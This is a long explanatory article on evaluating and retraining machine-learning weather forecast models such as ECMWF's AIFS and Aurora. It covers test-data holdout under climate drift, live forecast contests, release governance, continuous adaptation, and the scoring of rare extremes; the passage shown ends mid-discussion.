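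If the current model does badly, the team can retrain it and run the old inputs and model alongside the new inputs and model. ECMWF did this in 2026, running the old IFS with the old AIFS models and the new IFS with the new ones (Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*). This comparison shows users what they will receive, but the team also needs to run the old model on the new inputs to learn what effect the input upgrade has on its own.

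The samples should cover a full year if possible. ECMWF's five months of prototype data included no January, February or March, the months in which it later measured the 30% rise in Arctic errors.

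## How should test data be held back when conditions drift?

Developers can prepare for a planned upgrade by running the model on samples of the new input. To estimate how well it will forecast future weather, they have to test it on past weather that was left out of its training. Such data are hard to set aside because each day's weather resembles the previous day's and the climate is changing.

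### Why random splits flatter a weather model

A common method in machine learning is to hold back a random 10% of the examples for testing and train on the rest. With weather data, this leaks test answers into the training set. Each AIFS training example has two weather states six hours apart as inputs and the next state, six hours later, as the target. Suppose the example whose target is the noon state is in the test set. The noon state is also an input to the examples whose targets are the 6 pm and midnight states, and the chance that at least one of those is in the training set is 1 − 0.1² = 99%.

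Neighbouring hours would help even if the noon map itself were missing. Suppose a temperature has a variance of 1 around its normal value, and each value depends only on the one before, with correlation ρ. The best possible forecast from the past then has an error variance of 1 − ρ². A model that had memorised the values on both sides could interpolate between them, with an error variance of

(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²).

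For ρ = 0.9 these are 0.19 and 0.105, so the memorising model's squared error would be 45% lower than that of the best honest forecast.

A random split also exposes the model to the future climate during training. If developers split 1979–2022 at random, the training and test sets both have an average date near the start of 2001. The test then measures how well the model forecasts a climate it was trained on, but its users need forecasts for 2026. Developers usually divide each variable by its standard deviation before training, and they should calculate that figure from the training years alone, because including the test years can leak a little information about them.

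A random holdout is still useful as a baseline. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained climate models on a random 90% of simulated data for 1850–2014 and scored them on the remaining 10% and on 2015–2023. They took the percentage difference in error as the effect of the shift. If leakage makes the baseline error too low, this method overstates that effect. ClimaX, one of their models, had also been pre-trained on simulations from the same archive, so its test data were not entirely new to it.

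### Four designs that respect time

The alternatives all use a chronological holdout, in which the test data are later than the training data. The table shows the last six years of a record, and all earlier years are used for training.

| Design | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One later block | train | train | train | train | test | test |
| Rolling origin, round 1 | train | train | train | test | – | – |
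| Rolling origin, round 2 | train | train | train | train | test | – |
| Rolling origin, round 3 | train | train | train | train | train | test |
| Gap | train | train | train | unused | test | test |
| Test-then-train | train | train | train | test, then train | test, then train | test, then train |

The simplest design is to hold back a single block of time after the training period, which needs only one training run. *S2S-JEPA* (2026), which describes a learned model for forecasts several weeks ahead, uses 102 start dates between December 2023 and November 2025 for testing. Two full years give every season equal weight, but both years may be unusual.

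A rolling origin repeats the test with successive cut-off dates. It shows whether a method works in several years, but each cut-off requires a new training run. At three days per run, training AIFS for five cut-offs would take about 15 days.

A gap between the training and test periods is needed because weather on the first test days would otherwise be correlated with weather on the last training days. A few weeks are enough for most of the atmosphere, but soil moisture and sea temperature can stay unusual for months. A longer gap also makes the test more realistic, because people usually use models well after their training data ends. AIFS Single 1.1 was trained on data up to the end of 2022 and was in service from August 2025 to May 2026, so it forecast weather about 2.7 to 3.4 years beyond its training data. A test that began in January 2023 would have evaluated it on weather closer to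 its training data than any it forecast in service.

In test-then-train scoring, the model predicts each case before learning from it, so every case serves as both test and training data. Xiong and colleagues ran Aurora this way on a 54-year stream. Training has to respect the lead time, so the model can't learn from a ten-day forecast until ten days after it is issued. Because this method tests a system that keeps updating, a good score is weak evidence of how well a fixed model would perform over time.

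### Standard test years wear out

WeatherBench 2 uses 2020 as its main test year and provides the data, the scoring code and forecasts from leading models. A team with a new model can compare it with GraphCast on the same days and grid, using the same scores. Without a shared test year, each team could choose one that suited its model.

A held-out year becomes less reliable as a test when people use it repeatedly. Suppose a team tries several equally good variants of a model, whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The best of ten will look about 0.8% better than average, and the best of 100 about 1.3% better, but that advantage would vanish on a new year. For comparison, ECMWF gains roughly 2% in a year of development. Variants of one model tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but selection also happens between teams. If researchers copy the designs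 that did well on 2020, the field can fit that year even if each team looks at its test score only once.

Scores for 2018 and 2020 differed only slightly, which suggests that the choice of year mattered little for the models of the time. This does not rule out overfitting by models designed since then.

A fixed test year also becomes unusable for operational models. AIFS was trained on 2020, so its score for that year would overstate its skill. ECMWF could keep 2020 out of training, but it would then lose a year of training data to preserve a test on weather from six years ago.

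### One year cannot show a trend

A single test year gives one average error, which combines the quality of the model with the difficulty of that year's weather. With n consecutive years, the standard error of a straight-line trend is

s / √[ n(n² − 1) / 12 ],

where s is the random variation from year to year. Suppose s is 3% of the error and the model is getting worse by 0.25% a year, about the rate found for Aurora. Two test years give a standard error of 4.2% a year, many times the trend itself. An 80% chance of detecting the trend would take 24 years. If a frozen reference reduced the random variation to 1%, it would still take 12. The signed error would reveal a warming-related bias sooner, but that too needs more than one year.

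### The newest data are wanted twice

The most recent data are the most useful for training because they are closest to the climate and the analysis that the model will be used with. They are also the only fair test of how well the model works now, but developers cannot use the same month to both train and test a model.

ECMWF faced this conflict with AIFS ENS v2. It reports pre-training the model on ERA5 for 1979–2022 for 300,000 steps, then fine-tuning it on 2018–2024 for 7,900 steps. The fine-tuning data included the early analyses from IFS Cycle 50r1 that were available at the time. If ECMWF had held all of those analyses back for testing, the model could not have learned the new analysis. ECMWF trained on them and published scorecards for January to March 2026, a period that was new to the model but covered only one season.

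China's weather service tested its learned ensemble, Fengqing, over a longer period. Zhao (2026), in *“Fengqing” AI Global Short- and Medium-Range Ensemble Forecasting System Passes Review*, reports that the system passed its operational review after a test on independent data from January 2025 to August 2026. Its average forecast of the large-scale flow remained useful for 11 days, and it scored better than ECMWF's ensembles on some measures. A test of twenty months is much better than one of three, although this one covers January to August twice and September to December only once.

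Developers can get around this conflict by testing the training recipe rather than the finished model. They train a version on data up to an earlier date, test it on the following years, and then use the same recipe to train the released model on all the data. The released model therefore enters service without a test score of its own. Versions of GraphCast generally did better when trained on more recent data, so the earlier version's score probably slightly underestimates the released model's performance, but a faulty final training run could make the released model worse than that score suggests.

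### Forecasts lodged before the outcome exists

A forecast that someone publishes before the weather happens cannot have been trained on the outcome. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest applies this principle to forecasts three and four weeks ahead. ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts* gives the timetable for the current period:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday 12 November, 00 UTC | Latest time stamp allowed on the input data |
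| Sunday 15 November, 23:59 UTC | Deadline for submission |
| 30 November – 6 December | First week that the forecasts cover |
| 7 – 13 December | Second week that the forecasts cover |
| Friday 18 December | ECMWF publishes the scores |

The four-day window lets teams with slower computers take part. ECMWF has to trust teams not to use data from those four days, which would shorten the lead time to the first forecast week from 18 days to 14. According to its *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026), ECMWF has released the submitted forecasts the day after the deadline since August 2026, so outsiders can check the scores.

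To enter the final ranking, a team must submit forecasts from the same model every week for 13 weeks. ECMWF asks teams to make only minimal changes during that time and to save larger ones for the break between periods. A team can enter up to three models, which limits how many variants it can try.

Each forecast divides the normal range of temperature, pressure or rainfall into five equally likely parts and gives a probability for each. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* scores it with the ranked probability skill score,

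RPSS = 1 − Σ (Y_k − O_k)² / Σ (P_k − O_k)².

Here Y_k is the forecast probability of the lowest k parts combined, P_k is the normal probability of the same parts, and O_k is 1 if the outcome fell in one of them and 0 otherwise. A forecast that always gives 20% to each part scores zero. To score a whole period, ECMWF sums the numerator and denominator separately over all weeks and places before dividing, so a few weeks with a small denominator cannot dominate the result.

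A team can earn a positive score for temperature just by knowing that the climate has warmed, because the normal range comes from 20 years of past data. Suppose the true chances of the five parts, from coldest to warmest, are now 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. A team that forecasts these figures every week, without predicting any weather, has an expected score of about 0.08. *S2S-JEPA* avoids this by removing a linear temperature trend from the forecasts and the observations before scoring them.

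*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat the normal climate at both lead times in the contest's first period, September to November 2025, and that seven did so from December to February. The paper suggests that teams had improved their systems. The winter may also have been easier to predict, and comparing these results with those of an unchanged model over both periods would help separate the two explanations.

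MicroDuet, from a team led by Microsoft, came first in both periods and significantly outperformed the IFS for every variable and lead time. It corrects IFS forecasts rather than replacing them. The best purely learned model, a version of AIFS, seldom significantly outperformed the IFS except for rainfall. For March to May 2026, ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists three different teams as top scorers: CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42.

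An earlier contest shows why submitting forecasts in advance matters. *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning* (2018) reports that its method beat the best competitor in all four tasks over 26 forecast dates in 2017 and 2018. But, as the paper points out, the competitors forecast in real time, while the researchers scored their own method afterward. Even researchers who train only on earlier data may choose a design partly because they know which designs did well.

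Daily forecasts now have live rankings too. The weather company Brightband runs one called *Operational WeatherBench*. *Global Weather Model Leaderboard* (2026) describes another, which scores nine systems for 24 cities and compares them only on cases that all nine forecast, so that no system gains an advantage from missing difficult days.

Live tests are slow, however. A new model starts with no record, and a 13-week period covers only one season. Teams also change their models between periods, so the rankings can show which team is ahead but not whether a fixed model is losing accuracy over time.

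### Can seasons stand in for climate change?

Researchers cannot yet test models on data from the future climate, but they can look for a similar shift in existing data. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose using the seasons, for example by training a model on winter and testing it on summer. Because summer may be harder to predict, they divide the model's error by that of a model trained on summer. If the winter-trained model has an error of 1.5 and the summer-trained model 1.2, the ratio is 1.25, so the shift increased the error by 25%.

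Researchers tested whether networks that cope better with a change of season also cope better with a changed climate. They used 200 small networks that predict monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and the large-scale flow. They trained each design on one season and tested it on the opposite season, then separately trained it on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs that coped better with the change of season also coped better with the later climate, a statistically significant relationship. The relationship became unreliable where climate change hardly affected the differences between networks.

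This supports using seasons to rank designs, but some of the correlation may arise because a network that is good at predicting rainfall in general will do well on both tests. Showing that seasonal tests provide information about robustness would require comparing networks that perform equally well on ordinary test data. Developers also cannot use the correlation to predict how much a model's error will grow.

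The argument for the method assumes that seasons and climate change both alter P(x), the frequency of different inputs, while the laws that link inputs to outcomes stay the same. Agana Navarro and colleagues argue that climate change also alters P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the input. Whether it does depends partly on the model's inputs. If they don't include carbon dioxide, P(y|x) changes as the gas accumulates, and a switch from winter to summer does not test that change.

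Operational weather models also differ from these networks because they are trained on all seasons. AIFS was trained on many summers and has to forecast slightly warmer ones. Developers could train a copy without summer data, but this would test a much larger shift than a few years of warming. Like withholding extreme events from training, it would stress-test the design but wouldn't predict how the released model's accuracy will change over time.

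### Can developers extrapolate a model into the future?

If a model changes in a regular way each time developers retrain it, they might be able to predict the next version before the data for it exist. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this on news articles, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photographs. If θ_t is the list of all the numbers in the network after training at time t, the simplest extrapolation is

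θ_future = θ_t + α (θ_t − θ_{t−1}),

where α sets how far to continue in the direction of the last change. They also tried averaging old versions and shrinking all the numbers in the latest version slightly. To choose settings such as α, they used only past data, picking the value that would have worked best one step earlier.

No method consistently did better than using the latest model. Shrinking helped with the language tasks but did worse on several others. As a check, the researchers chose α for news summaries using future data. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative, so the last change was a poor guide to the next. Models still needed updates, though. On news text, a model left unchanged had about 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word, than one updated monthly.

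None of these tasks involved weather, and the climate warms more steadily than the news changes. Madaan and colleagues conclude that predicting the future requires an explicit assumption about how the data will change. Meteorologists can assume, for example, that a cold bias will keep growing at its recent rate, and correct the forecasts accordingly. They would still have to test the correction on later years before relying on it.

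### A holdout plan that survives retraining

A team that retrains every year can combine these designs. In the table's example, a one-year gap separates the training data from each test year used to choose a recipe, so a model tested on 2026 was trained on data up to the end of 2024.

| Retraining date | Test years for choosing the recipe | Training data for the released model end in | Test of the released model |
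|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 2024, 2025, 2026 | 2026 | 2027 onwards |
| January 2028 | 2025, 2026, 2027 | 2027 | 2028 onwards |
| January 2029 | 2026, 2027, 2028 | 2028 | 2029 onwards |

The released model is always trained on the newest data. The team first uses each year's data as a live test, then uses it to choose recipes for three rounds, and after that uses it only for training. This limits how closely the recipes can fit any one year. The team should also record how many recipes it tried, because the winner among 100 recipes needs a larger lead than the winner among three.

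The plan requires 15 training runs to compare five recipes over three test years, which would take 45 days at AIFS's training speed. The team could save time by dropping the weakest recipes after the first test year or by making early comparisons with smaller networks.

The team should also keep running every released version. The version trained on data to the end of 2026 can be tested on 2027, 2028 and 2029 even after newer versions have trained on those years, so testing it takes no data away from them. If the team starts these forecasts from one fixed reanalysis and compares them with a frozen reference, it can separate the old version's loss of skill over time from the effects of a year that was harder to forecast or an upgrade to the inputs.

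## Who decides when a forecast model is retrained, and on what evidence?

A holdout plan can show which training recipe works best, but someone still has to decide when to retrain and whether to release the result. ECMWF keeps each version of AIFS fixed in daily use until it releases the next one. Other teams could retrain on set dates, retrain when an alarm goes off, or update the model automatically after every forecast.

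### Four retraining policies

Suppose a temperature forecast suddenly becomes 0.3 K too cold. The response depends on the policy:

| Policy | Main cost | Time to respond | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model frozen | Almost none | No response | The error stays, and users have to correct it themselves |
| Retrain once a year | Training and testing every year | Six months on average, plus the release | An update that nobody needed brings a new fault |
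| Retrain after an alarm | Constant monitoring, with staff ready to act | About three months to detect the bias, plus the release | A small decline never sets off the alarm |
| Adapt continuously | Updates after every forecast, and constant supervision | About a week to correct half the bias | The model learns from faulty data before anyone notices |

The three-month figure is the 87 days calculated earlier for a paired comparison in one place. The one-week figure comes from a method that Xiong and colleagues tested on Aurora.

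Training is a small part of the time it takes to fix a faulty forecast model. AIFS Single takes about three days to train, and AIFS ENS v2 took about a week on 32 graphics processors, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*. But ECMWF took six months to get from the launch of AIFS Single 1.0 to the successful release of version 1.1, which stopped the model from forecasting false rain by changing one number in the training objective. In that time, ECMWF had to notice the fault, find its cause, test the new model and repeat a failed launch.

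Another drawback of retraining soon after a change is that the new conditions make up only a small part of the training data. A team can first subtract the average error from its forecasts, then retrain when it has a full year of new data.

### How ECMWF released AIFS v2

Version 2 of AIFS Single kept the first training phase of version 1.1. ECMWF changed the fine-tuning years from 2016–2022 to 2018–2024 and added prototype data from IFS Cycle 50r1, according to *AIFS Single v2*. ECMWF describes the change as adding two years of data, but it also dropped 2016 and 2017.

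ECMWF (2026) describes how its developers chose the final model for AIFS Single 1.0. They first trained trial models on a grid of about one degree, which has less than a tenth as many points as the full grid of about 30 km. They then retrained the most promising designs on the full grid, tested them more rigorously and picked one. Starting with the coarse grid saves a great deal of computing, but it may not identify the design that performs best at full resolution.

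For version 2, ECMWF published scorecards covering January to March 2026, ran the new system beside the old one and gave users test data. The IFS test phase began on 19 February. ECMWF then expected the AIFS phase to follow within a couple of weeks and the launch to come in late April, according to its *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026). Instead, the AIFS phase began on 14 April and the launch moved to 12 May, so users had almost twelve weeks of test data from the IFS but only four from AIFS. They had just 16 days to adjust their AIFS data orders, because ECMWF froze the ordering system on 30 April, according to its *Confirmation* (2026).

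Four weeks of parallel running can reveal missing files and large errors, but that is too short to detect a bias of 0.3 K. Only the ten-day forecasts issued in the first 18 days could be checked before the launch. The scorecards were therefore the main evidence on accuracy.

Users who were happy with their test data switched on a setting called "Ready to Migrate". This confirmed that their data orders worked, but did not record their opinion of the forecasts. ECMWF moved everyone to the new system on the same day and made the essential changes for users who had not responded.

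The new IFS and both AIFS models went live with the 06 UTC run on 12 May 2026. ECMWF published the AIFS weights under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt them. Outsiders can run the models but cannot repeat the training, because ECMWF has not released the prototype data from Cycle 50r1. ECMWF also updated its public lists of known issues. The list for AIFS Single includes winds that are too weak around cyclones and light rain over the Sahara when none is likely. Resolved problems stay on the list, in grey, for people who study old forecasts.

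### The version history

The table shows when each version went live and how old its newest training data were by then. Most of the dates come from ECMWF's *AIFS ENS*, which covers both models.

| Version | Went live | ERA5 years | Fine-tuning years | Age of newest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 0.1 | 13 October 2023 | 1979–2018 | 2019–2020 | 2.8 years |
| Single 0.2 | 10 January 2024 | similar to 0.2.1 | similar to 0.2.1 | about 3 years |
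| Single 0.2.1 | 21 February 2024 | 1979–2020 | 2019–2020 | 3.1 years |
| Single 1.0 | 25 February 2025 | 1979–2022 | 2016–2022 | 2.2 years |
| Single 1.1 | 27 August 2025 | 1979–2022 | 2016–2022 | 2.7 years |
| Single 2 | 12 May 2026 | 1979–2022 | 2018–2024 | 1.4 years |
| ENS 0.1 | 21 June 2024 | not listed | not listed | – |
| ENS 1 | mid-2025 | 1979–2022 | 2016–2023 | about 1.5 years |
| ENS 2 | 12 May 2026 | 1979–2022 | 2018–2024 | 1.4 years |

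ECMWF's pages give three different launch dates for AIFS ENS 1: June 2025, July 2025 (in *Integrated Forecasting System*) and 27 August 2025.

The gaps between versions of AIFS Single range from six weeks to a year, so ECMWF does not follow a fixed schedule. The main reasons for the releases were a finer grid, rain forecasts, new variables, the false rain and the IFS upgrade. ECMWF does not give a slow loss of accuracy as the reason for any release. Version 1.1 used data from the same years as version 1.0, so a new version does not always use newer data.

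### Who approves a release?

*The ECMWF research to operations (R2O) process* (Buizza, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes how ECMWF approves upgrades to the IFS. A working group from the research and forecast departments manages each upgrade. The developers test their changes on past seasons, and then the forecast department runs the new system in parallel with the old one and evaluates it independently. This usually produces about a year of forecasts from both systems to compare. The working group recommends whether to go ahead, and ECMWF's directors decide. In the winter of 2016–17, testers found problems in Cycle 43r3, and ECMWF delayed its release by three months.

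The criteria leave room for judgement. *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) describes a new cycle as ready if it improves the forecasts, makes the simulated Earth system more realistic or adds useful products. ECMWF considers all three, but can release a cycle that barely changes the scores. The paper also acknowledges that ECMWF may lack a consistent way to judge scores when an upgrade changes the analysis, the problem that arose again with Cycle 50r1.

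ECMWF does not appear to have published a similar account for AIFS or said who approved version 2. Meteorological Technology International's *ECMWF appoints two deputy director generals* reports that Jørn Kristiansen is now director of forecasts and Irina Sandu director of science and innovation. The two departments that handled IFS upgrades in 2017 probably share the work on AIFS too, but this is a guess.

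ECMWF also appears not to have published criteria for what kind of failure would make it restore the previous version. It has rolled AIFS back once, after the first launch of version 1.1 failed. That was easy because version 1.0 could use the same input. Rolling back version 2 would be harder because the older AIFS models perform badly with analyses from Cycle 50r1. Restoring their accuracy would also mean bringing back the old IFS.

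A team planning a joint launch like this should write its rollback rule beforehand. The rule might be to restore the old pair of systems if two runs in a row fail, or if temperatures in any large region are more than 1 K too high or too low for a week. The team would also have to keep the old pair running until the risk had passed.

### Accepting a slightly worse score

AIFS Single v2 produces less smooth forecasts than version 1.1. Chantry and colleagues report that this slightly worsened the RMSE and the anomaly correlation, but they consider the new forecasts more useful.

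Smoothing can improve the RMSE without adding any information. Let σ_f and σ_o be the typical sizes of the forecast and observed anomalies, and let r be the correlation between them. If the average anomalies are zero, the mean squared error is

MSE = σ_f² + σ_o² − 2 r σ_f σ_o.

Suppose the observed anomalies have a size of 1 and the correlation is 0.8. A forecast with anomalies of the right size has a mean squared error of 0.40. Shrinking every anomaly by a fifth reduces the error to 0.36, even though the forecast storms and heatwaves are now too weak. The anomaly correlation stays the same in this example, but real smoothing can raise it because it mainly removes small features, which are the hardest to put in the right place.

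A rule that blocked any release with a worse RMSE or anomaly correlation would therefore have blocked version 2. A rule based on the average score for the first five days might have allowed it, because most scores improved over that range. But if applied year after year, either rule would tend to favour smoother forecasts.

Smooth forecasts cause practical problems. Software that draws weather fronts looks for places where temperature changes sharply, so it finds fewer fronts as the forecast becomes smoother with lead time. Smoothing also affects cloud forecasts. The sky is often either clear or overcast, but Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS Single 1.1 predicted partial cloud too often. They compared two AIFS models with similar anomaly correlations and found that one kept more detail at scales of around 500 km, a difference the correlation did not show.

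A less smooth forecast is not always better, because random noise also adds detail. In the example above, adding enough noise to the shrunken forecast to bring its anomalies back to the right size would raise the mean squared error to 0.72, while restoring the real anomalies gives an error of 0.40. A limit on how much the error may rise can therefore distinguish useful detail from noise.

Before it sees the results, the team should set a limit on how much accuracy it will give up for realism and decide how to measure realism. One suitable measure is the strength of rising and sinking air in the tropics, which AIFS Single v2 represents much better than its predecessor, according to Clare and colleagues. People outside the development team should then judge whether the gain in realism is worth the loss of accuracy. ECMWF published the losses in its scorecards, so users can judge for themselves.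 But the published explanation came from the developers on launch day and didn't say how much accuracy they were willing to lose.

### A model that adjusts after every forecast

Continuous adaptation avoids the wait for a new release. Xiong and colleagues froze a version of Aurora trained on 1960s data and added three small components that keep changing while the model runs.

The first component corrects errors that depend on the current weather. Before deployment, Xiong and colleagues calculated how small changes to the last layers of the network would have affected its past errors. A few directions of change accounted for most of the effect, so they allowed the network to change only in those directions. If h is the input to a layer and W its original parameters, the adjusted output is

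W h + U A Vᵀ h.

V selects up to 128 directions in the input, and U does the same for the output. Both stay fixed while A, which has at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per layer, changes. After each six-hour forecast, the method compares the result with ERA5 and adjusts A slightly to reduce the error. The correction depends on the weather because h does.

The second component is a running memory of the errors that remain. For each variable and grid point, the method updates the memory b with the latest remaining error r:

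b_new = (1 − α) b + α r, where α = 1 − 2^(−1/7) ≈ 0.094.

The midnight and noon forecasts have separate memories, each updated once a day. The value of α gives the memory a half-life of seven days, so an error from a week ago counts half as much as a new one. If the forecasts suddenly become 0.3 K too cold, the memory reaches 0.15 K after one week and about 0.23 K after two. Xiong and colleagues also tried half-lives of 1, 30 and 90 days, but seven days worked best overall.

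The third component is a gate that decides how much of the memory to add. If d is the weather-dependent correction, the final forecast is

frozen forecast + d + q b,

where q is between 0 and 1. The gate starts at 0.5 for each variable. After each forecast, the method calculates the loss without the memory, ℓ₁, and with all of it, ℓ₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then sets

q_new = q e^(−ηℓ₂) / [ (1 − q) e^(−ηℓ₁) + q e^(−ηℓ₂) ].

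The rate η is 1 in the main experiments. If the loss is 0.3 without the memory and 0.2 with it, q rises from 0.5 to about 0.52. For temperature near the ground, q gradually approached 1, so the model came to use almost the whole memory. For wind, q fell below 0.5.

### How much did adaptation help?

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on the years 1969–2022 and compared it with six other ways of adapting a model. The table gives the mean squared error of six-hour forecasts as a percentage of the frozen model's error. δ-Adapter performed best among the other methods. The simple correction adds a running estimate of the bias to the frozen model's forecasts, without the method's other two components.

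| Variable | Best rival | Simple correction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | 95% | 79% | 77% |
| Large-scale flow | 48% | 44% | 41% |
| Sea-level pressure | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| East–west wind near the ground | 99% | 102% | 99% |

Averaged over 69 variables and lead times from 6 to 72 hours, the full method's mean squared error was 4.2% lower than δ-Adapter's. The simple correction achieved over 90% of the improvement for temperature, so most of that gain did not require changing the network. It made wind forecasts slightly worse, which shows why the gate is useful.

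Some of the improvement is unrelated to climate change. The frozen model's squared error for temperature was about 0.05 K² higher than the adapted model's in the first years and about 0.12 K² higher in the last. Roughly 40% of the final advantage was therefore already present at the start, probably because adaptation also corrected faults that Aurora had after training. AIFS would probably gain less, since its training data are more recent and cover 44 years instead of ten.

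Adapting the model over all 54 years took only about 57 processor-hours, compared with 576 for the original training. But the method is sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to A. Raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.003 increased the average squared error by 12%, and raising it to 0.005 more than doubled it. Most of the added error was in forecasts of the large-scale flow. Xiong and colleagues compared these rates on the same years as their main results, so the published gains may be slightly too high.

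### What the regret bound guarantees

Xiong and colleagues prove a limit on the gate's regret. Regret is how much worse the gate does than the better of two fixed choices, always adding the full memory or never adding it. Over T forecasts,

Σ [ (1 − q) ℓ₁ + q ℓ₂ ] − min( Σ ℓ₁, Σ ℓ₂ ) ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηT/8.

With one update a day for 54 years, T is about 19,700. At the best η, about 0.017, the average regret per forecast is at most 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1. The experiments used η = 1, which raises the limit to 0.125, and running the model longer hardly lowers it. This setting had the lowest average error of those tested, but the theorem guarantees little about its performance.

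The guarantee covers only the choice between using and ignoring the memory. It does not limit the harm from changes to A, so it would still hold if a high learning rate ruined both options. It also does not ensure that the adapted model will beat the frozen model or a retrained one. Each loss is a global average, so the forecast for one region could get worse while the total regret stayed small.

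### Approving a model that keeps changing

ECMWF's scorecards for version 2 of AIFS cover 90 days. If AIFS had adapted twice a day, it would have changed about 180 times in that period, and nobody would have tested the model running on launch day. Reviewers would have to approve the rule for updating the model instead of a fixed version, as regulators already do for some medical devices.

They would need to know how the rule responds to bad data. Suppose a faulty analysis is 2 K too warm for a week and the gate lets the whole memory through. By the end of the week, the memory would make the forecasts 1 K too warm, and they would still be 0.5 K too warm a week after the fault ended. The weather-dependent correction might also learn from the fault. To prevent this, the team could limit the size of the corrections and pause updates when the analysis changes suddenly.

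Reproducing an old forecast requires the exact state of the model at the time. For Aurora, the memory holds about two million numbers, or about 8 megabytes at four bytes per number, for each of the two daily runs. Storing it every day is easy, but the team must remember to do so and also save A and q. If a forecast goes badly wrong, investigators have to find out whether the cause was the original network, a recent correction or the data behind that correction.

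Adaptation is easier to roll back than a conventional update, because setting A and b to zero restores the original network at once. The saved memories are also a record of drift. If the correction for a region grows year after year, the frozen network is becoming less accurate there, even though the published forecasts still look good.

### Recalibrating the products that use the forecasts

An update can also disrupt products that other people build on the forecasts. Suppose an energy company has learned that a model is 0.5 K too cold at its site and adds 0.5 K to every forecast. If a new version removes the bias, the company's forecasts will be 0.5 K too warm until it removes the correction.

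ECMWF recalibrates its ecPoint rainfall product with every new IFS cycle, and can use the recalibration to improve the product as well as repair it. For Cycle 50r1, it increased the number of weather categories from about 400 to 1,400 and the minimum number of past cases in each from about 200 to 2,000. The calibration now needs at least 2.8 million cases, up from 80,000. ECMWF also added a measure of how dry the air near the ground is, partly because a user had reported that the product predicted too much rain.

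Most users have far less data. With daily errors of 2 K, a bias estimated at one site from four weeks of AIFS test data would have a standard error of almost 0.4 K, which is too large to check a correction of 0.5 K. Users can run the published AIFS weights on past dates to get more cases, but most of those forecasts would start from analyses made before Cycle 50r1 and might have a different bias. A model that adapts every day may also remove a bias that users are already correcting for.

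## What do daily scores miss?

Verification works because forecasts can be checked against new weather every day. But the worst heatwaves and storms, which people most need warnings about, are so rare that a given place may never have one while a model is in service.

### Too few events to count

An event that happens once in 50 years on average has a 2% chance of happening in any one year. The chance that a single location has no such event in a decade is therefore 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Forecasters would have to watch that location for about 148 years to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

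Pooling data from 1,000 stations helps by supplying 200 such events in a decade. If the events were independent and a model missed half of them, its miss rate would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. But one heatwave can cover 50 stations, so the 200 events might come from only four heatwaves, and the standard error would then be 25 points.

Pooling also assumes the places are alike, although a model that forecasts desert heat well could still fail on a coast. It also assumes rare events stay rare. As the climate warms, temperatures that used to occur once in 50 years occur more often, so the test gains cases, but those cases are less unusual than they once were.

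Global averages dilute these events further. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of grid points in global simulations, so a fault in cyclone forecasts can go unnoticed in the average, as the false rain did.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Researchers can collect more rare cases by counting records separately in every grid cell. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this for 244,450 cells, covering all land outside Antarctica, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They defined a heat record as a temperature above anything in ERA5 for the same cell and calendar month in 1979–2017, and defined cold and wind records similarly. In an unchanging climate, a month would have a 1-in-40 chance of beating the previous 39 years. For 2020, they found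 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though records in neighbouring cells often came from the same event.

The study compared GraphCast, Pangu and a third learned model, FuXi, with the IFS's single high-resolution forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than the IFS at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, the IFS was more accurate than all three learned models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank beyond day five. Results were similar for 2018 and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu set up for operational use.

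In two-day forecasts, the learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. If a forecast could never exceed an old record of 38 °C, it would be at least 1 °C too low on a 39 °C day and at least 3 °C too low on a 41 °C day.

However, errors would grow even without a cap. Suppose a model correctly forecasts the mean of the possible temperatures, and its forecasts explain 80% of the variance in temperature. Its forecasts will average 8 K above normal for days that turn out 10 K warmer than normal, and 12 K above normal for days that turn out 15 K warmer. The shortfall grows from 2 K to 3 K because the researcher picked the days by their outcome. That selection affects the IFS too, yet its errors grew much less, and for cold records they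 hardly grew at all. The difference in error growth between the learned models and the IFS is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the learned models than the fact that their errors grew.

A temperature that sets a monthly record may also be within the range of a network's training data, because a record for May can be ordinary in July, and the network has trained on many Julys.

### The forecaster's dilemma

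Scoring forecasts only in cases where an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that every day has a 10% chance of reaching 40 °C and otherwise reaches 30 °C, and that nobody can tell in advance which days will be hot. One forecaster always predicts the average, 31 °C, and another always predicts 40 °C. On the hot days, the first is wrong by 9 K and the second is right. But over all days, the mean squared error is 9 K² for the first and 90 K² for the second.

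The remedy is to keep every day in the test but give more weight to the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. One such score is the CRPS restricted to values above a threshold t:

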